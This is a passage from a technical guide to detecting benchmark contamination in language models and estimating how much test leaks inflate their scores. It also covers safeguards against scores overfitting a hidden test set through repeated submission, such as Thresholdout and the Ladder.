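| What the evaluator can see | What the check compares | What has to be true for the check to work |
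|---|---|---|
| Training data | Test items with training documents | Leaked copies keep enough of the wording or meaning to match |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model finds suspect items and unseen items | The two sets differ only in whether the model trained on them |
| Token probabilities | The published order of the items with random orders | The items could equally have come in any order |
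| Text output | The model's continuation of an item with the real one | Nobody could guess the real continuation |
| Internal activations | The model's internal state on suspect items and unseen items | The two sets differ only in whether the model trained on them |

### Searching the training data

The usual method is to search the training text for runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. K2-Horizon's check used runs of eight words, and GPT-3's developers used runs of 13. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied the 13-word rule to 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks, using samples of up to a million documents from each of four collections of training text. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample.

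Samples can easily miss a leak. If a collection has a billion documents and one of them contains the test, a random sample of a million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that document.

The study also checked whether overlap could explain why their model trained on filtered web pages beat one trained on a random selection by 2.05 percentage points. After the researchers removed the 163 test items that shared 13 words with the training text, the lead was 2.10 points, so exact copies were not responsible. The researchers concluded that this ruled out contamination, but a word search cannot rule out reworded copies.

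Word matching can also raise false alarms. A comprehension question about a Wikipedia paragraph matches the Wikipedia page even if the question and answer never leaked. Checking for shared runs of 13 words can miss leaks too, because a question of fewer than 13 words cannot match, and changing every tenth word of a longer one breaks every run.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a faster search tool that also finds similar wording. It lists 36 test items that only this looser search flagged. People checked the matches by hand and judged several to be real contamination with different wording, including a passage on the difference between direct and alternating current.

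Searching by meaning can also find reworded copies of test items. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) applied this method to the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The researchers retrieved the training documents closest to each test item and had a language model judge a sample of the matches. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found many exact copies and a few reworded ones. Most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type, so high similarity alone does not show a leak.

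Word searches also miss translated test questions, and training on these can raise scores. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four open-weight models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions and then tested the models on the English originals. Mistral's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own search or on signed records of what went into training.

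### Membership tests

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the text's likelihood. Training raises the likelihood of the training text, so an unusually high likelihood may mean that the model was trained on the text. Researchers call this kind of test "membership inference."

The simplest version uses the average log-probability of all the tokens. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, because unseen text usually contains a few surprising words and memorised text should contain fewer. Another version divides the average log-probability by the text's compressed size, to adjust for text that is easy for any model to predict.

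Researchers often report a test's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen seen item a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites results from a model that researchers deliberately trained on some items from two benchmarks, once or twice each. Six likelihood tests had AUCs between 46% and 53% on this model, hardly better than guessing.

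Many studies report higher figures, but Braun explains that their seen items were often older than their unseen ones, so a classifier can separate the two sets by topic and style without using the model. Translation is also a problem. When Abbas and colleagues tried a variant of Min-K% on the models they had trained in Arabic, its AUC on MMLU was between 33% and 44%, so it failed to detect the exposure that had raised the models' scores.

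### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for contamination that does not need a set of unseen items. Builders usually publish a benchmark as a file with the items in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may learn that order. The evaluator joins the items into one long text and measures the likelihood the model assigns to it in the published order and in many random orders. Every version contains the same items, so a model that is merely good at answering the questions will not assign a higher likelihood to the published order.

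If the evaluator tries *m* random orders and *b* of them are at least as likely as the published one, then

p = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the published order is likelier than all 99 random orders, *b* is 0 and p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four random orders are likelier than the published one, *b* is 4 and p = 5/100 = 0.05. For a model that has never seen the file, each of the 100 orders has the same chance of ranking first, so the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The evaluator therefore knows the false-alarm rate without knowing anything about the training data.

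This test works only if the items could equally have come in any order, a property called exchangeability. If the builder sorted the questions by topic or numbered them, a model that has never seen the file will still assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues had to set aside 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged models that could not have trained on them, such as GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark. Builders can avoid the problem by shuffling the items before publication and saying that they did.

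An evaluator who tests 100 clean models and flags every p-value of 0.01 or less should expect about one false alarm. The chance of at least one is 63%. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 1%, the evaluator has to divide the threshold by the number of tests and flag only p-values of 0.0001 or less. Getting a p-value that low takes at least 9,999 random orders per model.

Oren and colleagues also devised a version that needs less computation. The evaluator splits 1,000 items into, say, 50 blocks of 20 consecutive items and shuffles only within each block. The evaluator then subtracts the average log-likelihood of each block's shuffled versions from that of its published order. For a clean model, these differences should average zero. If they average 2 with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 5/√50, or about 0.7, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero and p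 is about 0.003.

To find out how many copies of a test set the test needs for detection, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus ten test sets, each inserted between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets inserted ten or more times, each with a p-value below one in ten billion, but none of the three inserted once. In further trials, the minimum for detection was around four copies.

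They then audited four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. They treated that result as borderline because they had run so many tests.

The order test can miss items that leaked one at a time, in a different order, or in paraphrased form. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not supply. The builder of a private test set can store its items in a random order and use the order test to check whether the file has leaked. But running the order test on a closed model would send the whole file to the developer, so the builder should do this only after retiring the set.

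### Why membership inference cannot prove training

An evaluator might accuse a developer of training on a benchmark because the model assigns suspiciously high probability to the benchmark's items. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same check would flag a model trained in the same way but without those items. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can measure this false positive rate. Doing so would require retraining the model many times without the items, and outsiders have neither the training data nor the money for the computing.

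Researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate from other texts, and Zhang and colleagues find a fault in each approach. Texts written after the model's training data was collected mention newer events, so whether the model was trained on them is not the only way they differ from the suspect texts. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference, but the stated date may be wrong, and the developer may have collected that kind of text much earlier than the cutoff.

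Comparing the published text with unpublished alternatives does not solve the problem either. If J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", a model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it would have trained on other text about Harry Potter.

That last objection matters less in a check for contamination than in a copyright case, because learning a test question from a forum discussion also counts as contamination. The other objections apply fully to benchmarks.

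Zhang and colleagues recommend three methods that do allow a sound estimate of the false-positive rate:

- **Random canaries.** Before publication, the builder picks one string at random from, say, 1,000 equally meaningless ones and puts it in the file. Later, the builder ranks all 1,000 by how likely the model finds them. A model that has not seen the file has a 1% chance of ranking the chosen string in the top ten. Nobody must repeat the string elsewhere, which rules out the shared BIG-bench canary.
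- **Watermarks.** A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the text uses slightly more green ones. A model trained on the text picks up the habit, so the builder can count green words in its output. This has worked when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark, but a benchmark makes up far less than 5% of a large model's training data.
- **Verbatim extraction.** The model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but for a passage of 50 tokens there are usually far too many for a lucky match.

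The order test is sound for the same reason as a random canary. If the builder shuffled the items, their order is one of a vast number of equally likely orders, and knowing it doesn't help a model predict anything else.

*DyePack* adapts the idea to models that return only text. The builder plants items in the test set and assigns their "correct" answers at random, so only a model that trained on the set should give those answers consistently. With four kinds of planted item and ten possible answers for each, a model that hadn't trained on the set would match all four only once in 10,000 times. The evaluator has to leave the planted items out of the score, and a developer who spots them can remove them before training.

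### Checks that need only text

Anyone who can prompt a model can check it for contamination by giving it the start of a test item and seeing whether it writes the rest. OpenAI found evidence of this kind when it probed three models for SWE-bench Verified. A long exact match is strong evidence of contamination, but a failure to complete the item shows little, because a model can gain from an item without being able to reproduce it.

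*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) describes a contamination test that does not require the model to recite anything. The model predicts the next token at selected points in a document, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from three similar documents added in front. The extracts usually help with unfamiliar text, because they show the model the text's style and vocabulary, but they tend to interfere with its recall of memorised text.

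The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that the extracts made worse. In one patent that a model had trained on, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 85%. In a newer patent, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 9%. Only about one prediction in ten changes, so the method concentrates on words that the document shares with the extracts. Checking 16 points in each of 100 documents takes 3,200 requests.

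Lau and colleagues tested the method on 11 open models with known training data. It separated datasets the models had seen from unseen ones with an AUC of 95%, compared with 73% for a version of the completion method. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen datasets, it detected 89% of the seen ones. Even at those rates, if a model had seen ten of 100 datasets, an evaluator who checked them all would flag about nine correctly and four or five wrongly.

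The real false-alarm rate could be higher, because the unseen datasets were newer than the training data. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is the same one that Zhang and colleagues criticise. Lau and colleagues argue that a difference in topic would not easily explain why the extracts made predictions worse, but they accept that text output alone cannot prove that a model was trained on a dataset.

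The method worked much less well on leading commercial models. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between 2026 datasets and older ones they had probably seen. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were unreliable because, without the extracts, 93% of the time the models replied like an assistant instead of continuing the text. Stronger models also predict familiar text correctly with or without extracts, which leaves few changes to count. On all five models, MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets, although it has been public for years and is very likely to be in their training data.

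### Reading the model's activations

With an open-weight model, an evaluator can also examine activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. The evaluator trains a simple classifier, or probe, to tell suspect items from unseen ones by their activations. If the probe succeeds, the model may be processing familiar items differently, but the probe may also have detected a difference in topic or length.

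In August 2026, Braun tried to separate the two explanations. A difference in wording should be detectable in the model's first layer, while a memory of the item might appear only in later layers. Braun's statistic measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts the corresponding change for two groups of unseen items. The probe uses activations from the question alone because, if the answer were included, it might detect whether the model can solve the item rather than whether the model has seen it.

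In simulations with no contamination, a simpler version of the test that used the probe's raw accuracy raised a false alarm every time. Another version, which subtracted the accuracy of a classifier that used only surface features, had a false alarm rate between 3% and 99%, depending on how many features the classifier used. Braun's final version had a rate between 3% and 8%, against a target of 5%.

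On real models, however, the correction's variation between runs was larger than the random variation it was meant to be judged against. Allowing for this raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method also found no contamination in models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, so evaluators cannot yet use it to accuse a developer or to clear one.

A probe, like the likelihood tests, needs unseen items whose text is indistinguishable from that of the suspect items. Braun recommends that builders set aside a random part of every benchmark from the start. A matching set of clean items written later can only approximate that random part.

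### How later training can hide exposure

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They deliberately trained models on benchmark questions and tested ten detection methods. Several could detect the exposure at first. After further reasoning training, most methods did worse and some fell to about the level of guessing, but the models kept most of the points they had gained from the exposure. When a model that already reasoned well was trained on the questions at the end of its training, nearly every method did little better than guessing.

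Lau and colleagues found that their signal mostly survived later training. This does not contradict the other study, because they tested small models whose original training data included the text, and the later training taught those models to follow instructions, not to reason. Evaluators should give little weight to a negative result from these detectors on a reasoning model.

### Choosing items that several models have not seen

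An evaluator who suspects that part of a public benchmark has leaked may want to compare models on the clean part. The models must all be tested on the same items, so the evaluator needs items that none of them has seen. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) proposes a way to select them.

The method starts with items that all the models are known to have been trained on, such as the public training sections of well-known benchmarks. For each model, it compares how familiar a candidate item looks with how familiar these known items look. If there are 99 known items and the candidate looks less familiar than all of them, its p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. A low p-value is evidence that the model was not trained on the item.

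The method then takes each item's highest p-value across the models. An item with values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40 gets 0.40, because the third model may well have seen it. A standard statistical procedure uses these values to choose the items. The highest of many p-values is usually large even for items that only one model has seen, so Liu and colleagues adjust for this to avoid discarding too many clean items.

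The method guarantees that, on average, the share of selected items that at least one of the models was trained on will not exceed a level the evaluator chooses, such as 10%. This requires a large pool of candidates and assumes that the known items resemble the leaked candidates. In a simulation with four models and a target of 10%, 3.8% of the selected items were contaminated, compared with 36.6% when items were chosen separately for each model and only those on every list were kept.

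The method may still discard many clean items. In a test with 16 versions of the model Pythia, it kept 44.7% of the clean items, compared with 9.4% without the adjustment. The items it keeps may also be harder than the rest, because it selects those that look unfamiliar.

Even when the guarantee holds, some error remains. If 10% of the selected items have leaked and leakage raises the solve rate on those items by 30 points, the score is 3 points too high. The guarantee covers only exact copies, not paraphrases or translations. It could also fail if reasoning training makes leaked test items look unfamiliar but doesn't do the same to the known items.

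### What the evaluator may write

After a positive result, the evaluator should state the method, the p-value and the number of tests. For example, a report might say, "The published order of the items was more likely under the model than any of 9,999 random orders (p = 0.0001, one of 20 models tested). This is strong evidence that the model trained on the file." The evaluator should also state that the builder shuffled the items, or explain why their order can be treated as random. A high score on a likelihood test supports only a weaker statement, such as "The result is consistent with exposure, but we do not know the false-alarm rate." Neither result shows how much the exposure raised the benchmark score.

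A negative result is not enough to call the model uncontaminated. The evaluator can write: "We found no sign that the model trained on the file. In trials on a smaller model, this test detected files repeated ten times but missed files that appeared once, and it cannot detect paraphrases." For a reasoning model, the evaluator should add that later training may have hidden evidence of contamination.

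If the evaluator did not check for contamination, they should say so in the report and explain why, for example: "We did not test for contamination because the developer does not provide token probabilities and we did not want to send it the items again." If a check was unreliable, the evaluator should report that it gave no usable result instead of counting it as negative.

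## Estimating how much a leak raised the score

Even strong evidence that a model trained on a test item does not show that this changed its answer. To correct a score, the evaluator needs to know the effect of exposure:

effect = score with exposure − score the same system would have had without it

Researchers can't observe the score a system would have earned without the leak, because the developer trained the system only once. They can estimate it by training models with and without the test items, or by comparing the system's score on the exposed test with its score on a new, matching test.

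A simpler approach is to find the leaked items and mark them wrong. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, did this for four base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. They let each model keep writing after it answered a test question, and counted another test item as leaked if the model then wrote it out word for word with its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Marking leaked items wrong lowered the model's average score over 20 benchmarks by 16.6 points and moved it from first to last among the four.

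Those 16.6 points overstate what the detected leaks added, because the model could probably have solved many of the leaked items without having seen them. On GSM8K, its score fell by 74 points, from 91.2% to 17.2%, but these figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked items and 87% of the others correctly. If it would also have solved 87% of the leaked items without having seen them, the leak added only about 5 points. That estimate could be too low, since the model may have trained on the whole test and reproduced only part of it. The effect could be anywhere between 5 and 74 points, which is too wide a range to correct the score.

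### Experiments that plant the leak

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small language models from scratch and mixed a known number of copies of a test into each model's training text. The test was MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and their training texts contained from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test.

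Without any copies, the models solved almost none of the problems, and up to ten copies made little difference. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. Yet a single copy made the models assign much higher probabilities to the solutions. With one copy, most models predicted the solutions better than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate a clean model could with unlimited computing power. Exposure can therefore clearly change a model's probabilities without raising its score.

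The researchers also reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. Scores fell to about zero in both cases, so the models had memorised the solutions rather than learned to solve the problems.

The figure of 100 copies does not carry over to commercial models. The MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, the same copies would make up about 0.001%. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

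Further training can weaken a model's memory of the test. When the researchers trained on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new, the clean models became better at predicting the MATH solutions and the heavily contaminated ones became worse. Training on MATH's separate set of practice problems also helped models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and hurt those trained on more. In most cases, this practice also made models better at predicting solutions to altered problems, so the contaminated ones seem to have been learning some mathematics while forgetting the test. If a model's test score drops after such training, the effect of a leak may be wearing off.

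How much a leak raises a score also depends on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A model that recites a solution has to choose the memorised token at every step. With a 99% chance at each step, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

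In practice, the models usually became surer of the next token as a solution went on. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with the formula

loss at token *t* ≈ *E* + *A* × *t*^(−*α*)

where the loss is higher when the model finds the correct token less probable. If *E* is well above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the loss shrinks so quickly that the model can recite even very long solutions.

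An evaluator cannot remove the effect of a leak just by raising the temperature, because this also lowers other scores. The experiment also provides little evidence about models that are good at mathematics, because the clean models scored about zero and so had far more to gain from memory than a strong model would.

The effect can be much larger when someone deliberately trains on a test. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small, older models on the test items from nine of the ten tests in HELM-lite, a public collection, and kept the tenth unseen. One model with 139 million parameters beat the best score on the public leaderboard in all nine. It scored 87.0% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the unseen test, OpenBookQA, it scored 0%. OpenBookQA is multiple choice, so guessing would have scored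 about 25%, and the model was evidently not giving answers in the required form. Almost all of its 87% on MMLU was therefore the effect of exposure.

### LeakScale

Singh's LeakScale experiment compares each item's results with and without exposure. It uses 2,048 programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task has one missing value and four options for it. A private list determines which option is correct, and nothing in the task reveals it. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

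Singh divided the tasks into halves A and B, then trained two adapters for each model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model. One adapter learned the answers to half A and the other learned the answers to half B, with the same amount of other training material. Every task then had a score from an adapter that had seen its answer and a score from one that had not. The effect is the average difference between the two:

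| Model and tasks | Without exposure | With exposure | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) |

Each task is compared with itself, so the effect cannot come from leaked tasks being easier than the rest. The comparison relies on the two adapters differing only in which answers they learned. But Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

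The size of the effect also depends on Singh's settings. Each adapter was trained on every answer in its half 64 times, yet the gains were at most 11 of a possible 75 points. Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, and at different temperatures. Running them at higher strength might have produced larger gains. The figures from this experiment therefore cannot serve as a standard correction for other benchmarks.

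The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks, and were still between 2.8 and 5.6 points when the names of tables and data fields changed. Rewording did remove the gains in the MATH experiment, but those models had to reproduce a whole solution. The LeakScale models only had to recall one value linked to a code, and the code stayed the same in every version. Rewording a leaked test therefore may not remove the effect of the leak.

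### Clean twins

Most evaluators can't retrain a commercial model without the test items, but they can build a new test set that no system has seen and that matches the old one in content and difficulty. If the two sets match well, a system that scores higher on the old one has probably benefited from exposure to it. Researchers have built such sets for image recognition.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test designed to closely match GSM8K. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts, chosen partly so that their answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

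The team checked the match in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on it. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues thought these models could probably solve such problems whether or not they had seen them, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap. They considered it less likely that the developers of the leading models had filtered the training data better.

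A gap between scores on twin tests can have causes other than leaked items. One model with a large gap did not assign the GSM8K problems especially high probability. Its developers had used a second model to reward good reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about the solutions. Developers can also widen the gap by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the old test, so the gap measures the combined effect of these causes and any leak.

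Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for a match. They rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each new question, they drew an old one at random and imitated its topic and structure, without help from a language model. They accepted the new set only after it passed four tests:

- Models from before TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets.
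- A program that compares meanings found the questions in the new set about as similar to one another as those in the old set.
- A model trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
- People who had to find the new question among three were right 31.3% of the time, slightly less than by guessing.

Some of the 20 models they then tested scored up to 16 points lower on the new set. GPT-4 lost 11.1 points and Mistral 7B lost 8.5, although an earlier study had found that Mistral could reproduce hidden parts of TruthfulQA slightly more often than GPT-4. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison is another reason not to use a model's ability to recite a benchmark to estimate how much a leak raised its score.

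Haimes and colleagues also applied their checks to 50 published GSM1k problems, which failed two of the checks. The trained model could tell these problems from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance, and the two sets differed measurably in meaning. These results show that GSM1k is an imperfect match for GSM8K, but not that it is harder.

Both studies tested models that are now old. More recent comparisons often use annual exams, which have new questions every year. *MathArena* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than the change in human scores would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The 2025 edition was not entirely new either, because the researchers found similar versions of eight of its problems online.

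*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) used an Indian engineering entrance exam in the same way. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 2025 exam than on those from 2019 to 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.3 points lower. Several open models scored about the same or slightly higher. With about 190 new questions, a score has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so drops of this size are only weak evidence of exposure.

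For current coding agents, the closest thing to a twin is MaxxBench, released in October 2026. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another coding benchmark, DeepSWE. Qin and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points may come from familiarity with DeepSWE, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder.

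### Separating difficulty from exposure

A new test may be harder than the old one. When DeepSWE appeared in May 2026, VentureBeat (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on the new benchmark, and suggested that some models had been doing too well on "easier, potentially contaminated benchmarks". If the older benchmark was easier, though, Haiku could have scored much higher on it without any contamination. Comparing two unmatched tests cannot separate the effect of contamination from a difference in difficulty.

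As with visible and hidden test suites, the evaluator needs a baseline for difficulty, here from people or models that have seen neither set. MathArena used people who took the competition. If the human score at a given rank falls by 5 points from one year to the next, a clean model's score should fall by about the same amount. A model released before the old test can serve the same purpose:

exposure effect = tested system's gap − reference model's gap

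Suppose the old set and its twin each have 1,000 items. A new system scores 80% on the old set and 70% on the twin. An older model, which cannot have seen either set, scores 62% and 58%:

| | Old set | Clean twin | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 80% | 70% | 10 ± 3.8 points |
| Older model | 62% | 58% | 4 ± 4.3 points |
| Estimated effect of exposure | | | 6 ± 5.7 points |

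The best estimate is that difficulty accounts for 4 of the 10 points and exposure for the other 6, but the effect of exposure could plausibly be from 0.3 to 11.7 points. Each score *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000), which is between 1.3 and 1.6 points here. The standard error of the exposure estimate is the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors, or 2.9 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 4,000 items in each set, the range would narrow to about 3 to 9 points.

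This calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same items and will often get the same ones wrong. If the evaluator has the results for each item, comparing the models item by item will usually give a narrower range.

The estimate also assumes that the twin is harder by the same 4 points for both systems, which is risky if the older model is much weaker. Haimes and colleagues compare this to giving a young child two mathematics exams, one of which includes university questions. The child may get the same score on both, because the child can't answer the harder questions on either. If the older model in the example had scored 2% on both sets, the evaluator would have attributed all 10 points to exposure. In their own check, Haimes and colleagues helped the older models by showing them example questions and letting them choose more than one answer.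 Even so, the margins of error on the differences in difficulty ranged from 2.8 to 8 points, so the new set could have been several points harder and still passed the check.

Human results have a similar weakness. The 14 people who tried GSM8K and GSM1k varied too much in speed for their results to show a small difference in difficulty, and problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

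Setting aside a random part of the items before publication, as Braun recommends, avoids most of these problems. The published and withheld items then differ in difficulty only by chance, so the evaluator does not need an older model for comparison. In the example, the estimated effect of exposure would be the full 10 points, with a margin of 3.8 instead of 5.7.

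## How repeated use makes a hidden test set less reliable

Scores alone can make a hidden test set unreliable, even if no item leaks. Suppose a test has 300 yes-or-no questions that only the evaluator has seen. A developer writes 1,000 programs that answer at random, but each program always gives the same answer to the same question. The evaluator scores them all. About half score above 50% by luck, by an average of 2 or 3 percentage points. The developer discards the others and builds a final program that answers each question with the most common answer among the rest. It scores about 85% on this test and 50% on new questions.

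Blum and Hardt (2015) call this the boosting attack in *The Ladder*. Each lucky program is right slightly more often than chance on these 300 questions, and the majority vote combines hundreds of these small advantages. An honest developer wouldn't use random programs, but keeping every change that raised a score can have a milder version of the same effect.

### Systems chosen in advance

The problem comes from the order of events, and not just from the number of systems tested. If a developer chooses *k* systems before anyone scores them on *n* items, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* every score is within

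error ≤ √( ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

of the system's true solve rate. For a single system, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than *ε* to 2e^(−2*nε*²). With *k* systems, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the formula.

With 300 items and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is about 8 percentage points for one system, 12 for a hundred and 15 for ten thousand. (The usual 95% margin for one system is under 6 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin because it holds for any true solve rate and any scoring scale from 0 to 1.) Testing more systems therefore raises the limit only slowly, as long as the developer chose them all in advance.

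The random programs meet this condition, but the final program does not, because the developer built it from their scores. For 1,001 systems chosen in advance, the formula allows an error of about 13 points, but the final program's score is 35 points too high.

### Counting what the developer could have learned

A version of the formula still works if the evaluator counts possible replies instead of systems. Before testing starts, one could in principle list every series of replies the evaluator might give, along with the system the developer would choose after each. That list does not depend on the items, so its length can take the place of *k*. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use this argument to limit the error after repeated testing. For a developer who tests 50 systems on 300 items and then chooses a final one, it gives:

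| What the evaluator tells the developer | Possible series of replies | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 8 points |
| Whether each system is a new best, stopping after 7 new bests | About 16 million | 18 points |
| Whether each system is a new best, with no limit | About 560 trillion | 25 points |
| Every exact score | About 10^124 | 69 points |

These are upper limits on the error, which is usually far smaller. But a limit of 69 points is too high to give an evaluator who reports 50 exact scores any useful guarantee. The limits shrink as the test grows. With 5,000 items, the 18-point limit in the second row falls to about 4.5 points.

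### The reusable hold-out

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to answer many more questions about a hidden set safely. The developer has open access to a training set and can reach the hidden set only through a program called Thresholdout. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, such as ten. For each system the developer submits, Thresholdout does the following:

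1. It calculates the system's score on the training set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added to it, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

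For example, a system that scores 72% on the training set and 70% on the hidden set gets the reply "72%". A system that scores 90% and 70% might get the reply "71%", and the budget falls from ten to nine. A developer whose systems do equally well on both sets uses almost none of the budget and can safely make a very large number of queries. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence what a program reveals.

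Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random measurements each, labelled every record at random, and put half the records in the hidden set. A simulated analyst picked the 500 measurements that seemed most related to the labels, used the hidden set to confirm each one, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new records. When the analyst could use the hidden set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements carried some information, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

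An AI evaluator usually cannot score a system on its developer's training data, but could instead use a practice set drawn from the same pool as the hidden items. Most AI tests are too small for the mathematical guarantee. For 100 queries, a budget of ten and errors of at most 10 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 14 million hidden items. The method worked without the guarantee in the experiment, which used only 10,000 items and much looser settings than the proof requires, but that is no reason to assume it will work with 300.

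### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method for leaderboards, which need an accurate score only for the best system so far. The evaluator chooses a step size, for example 2 points, and then:

1. scores each new system on the hidden set without revealing the result;
2. compares it with the best published score;
3. if it is better by more than the step, publishes it, rounded to the nearest step;
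4. otherwise, repeats the old best score.

Suppose the best published score is 70%. A system that scores 71.3% gets the reply "70%", and its developer cannot tell whether it did slightly better or much worse. A system that scores 72.6% gets "72%", and the next system must score above 74% to set a new record. In the boosting attack, each new record makes another lucky record less likely, so the developer soon stops learning anything from the replies. The guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error from the attack on ordinary scores grows with the square root of that number.

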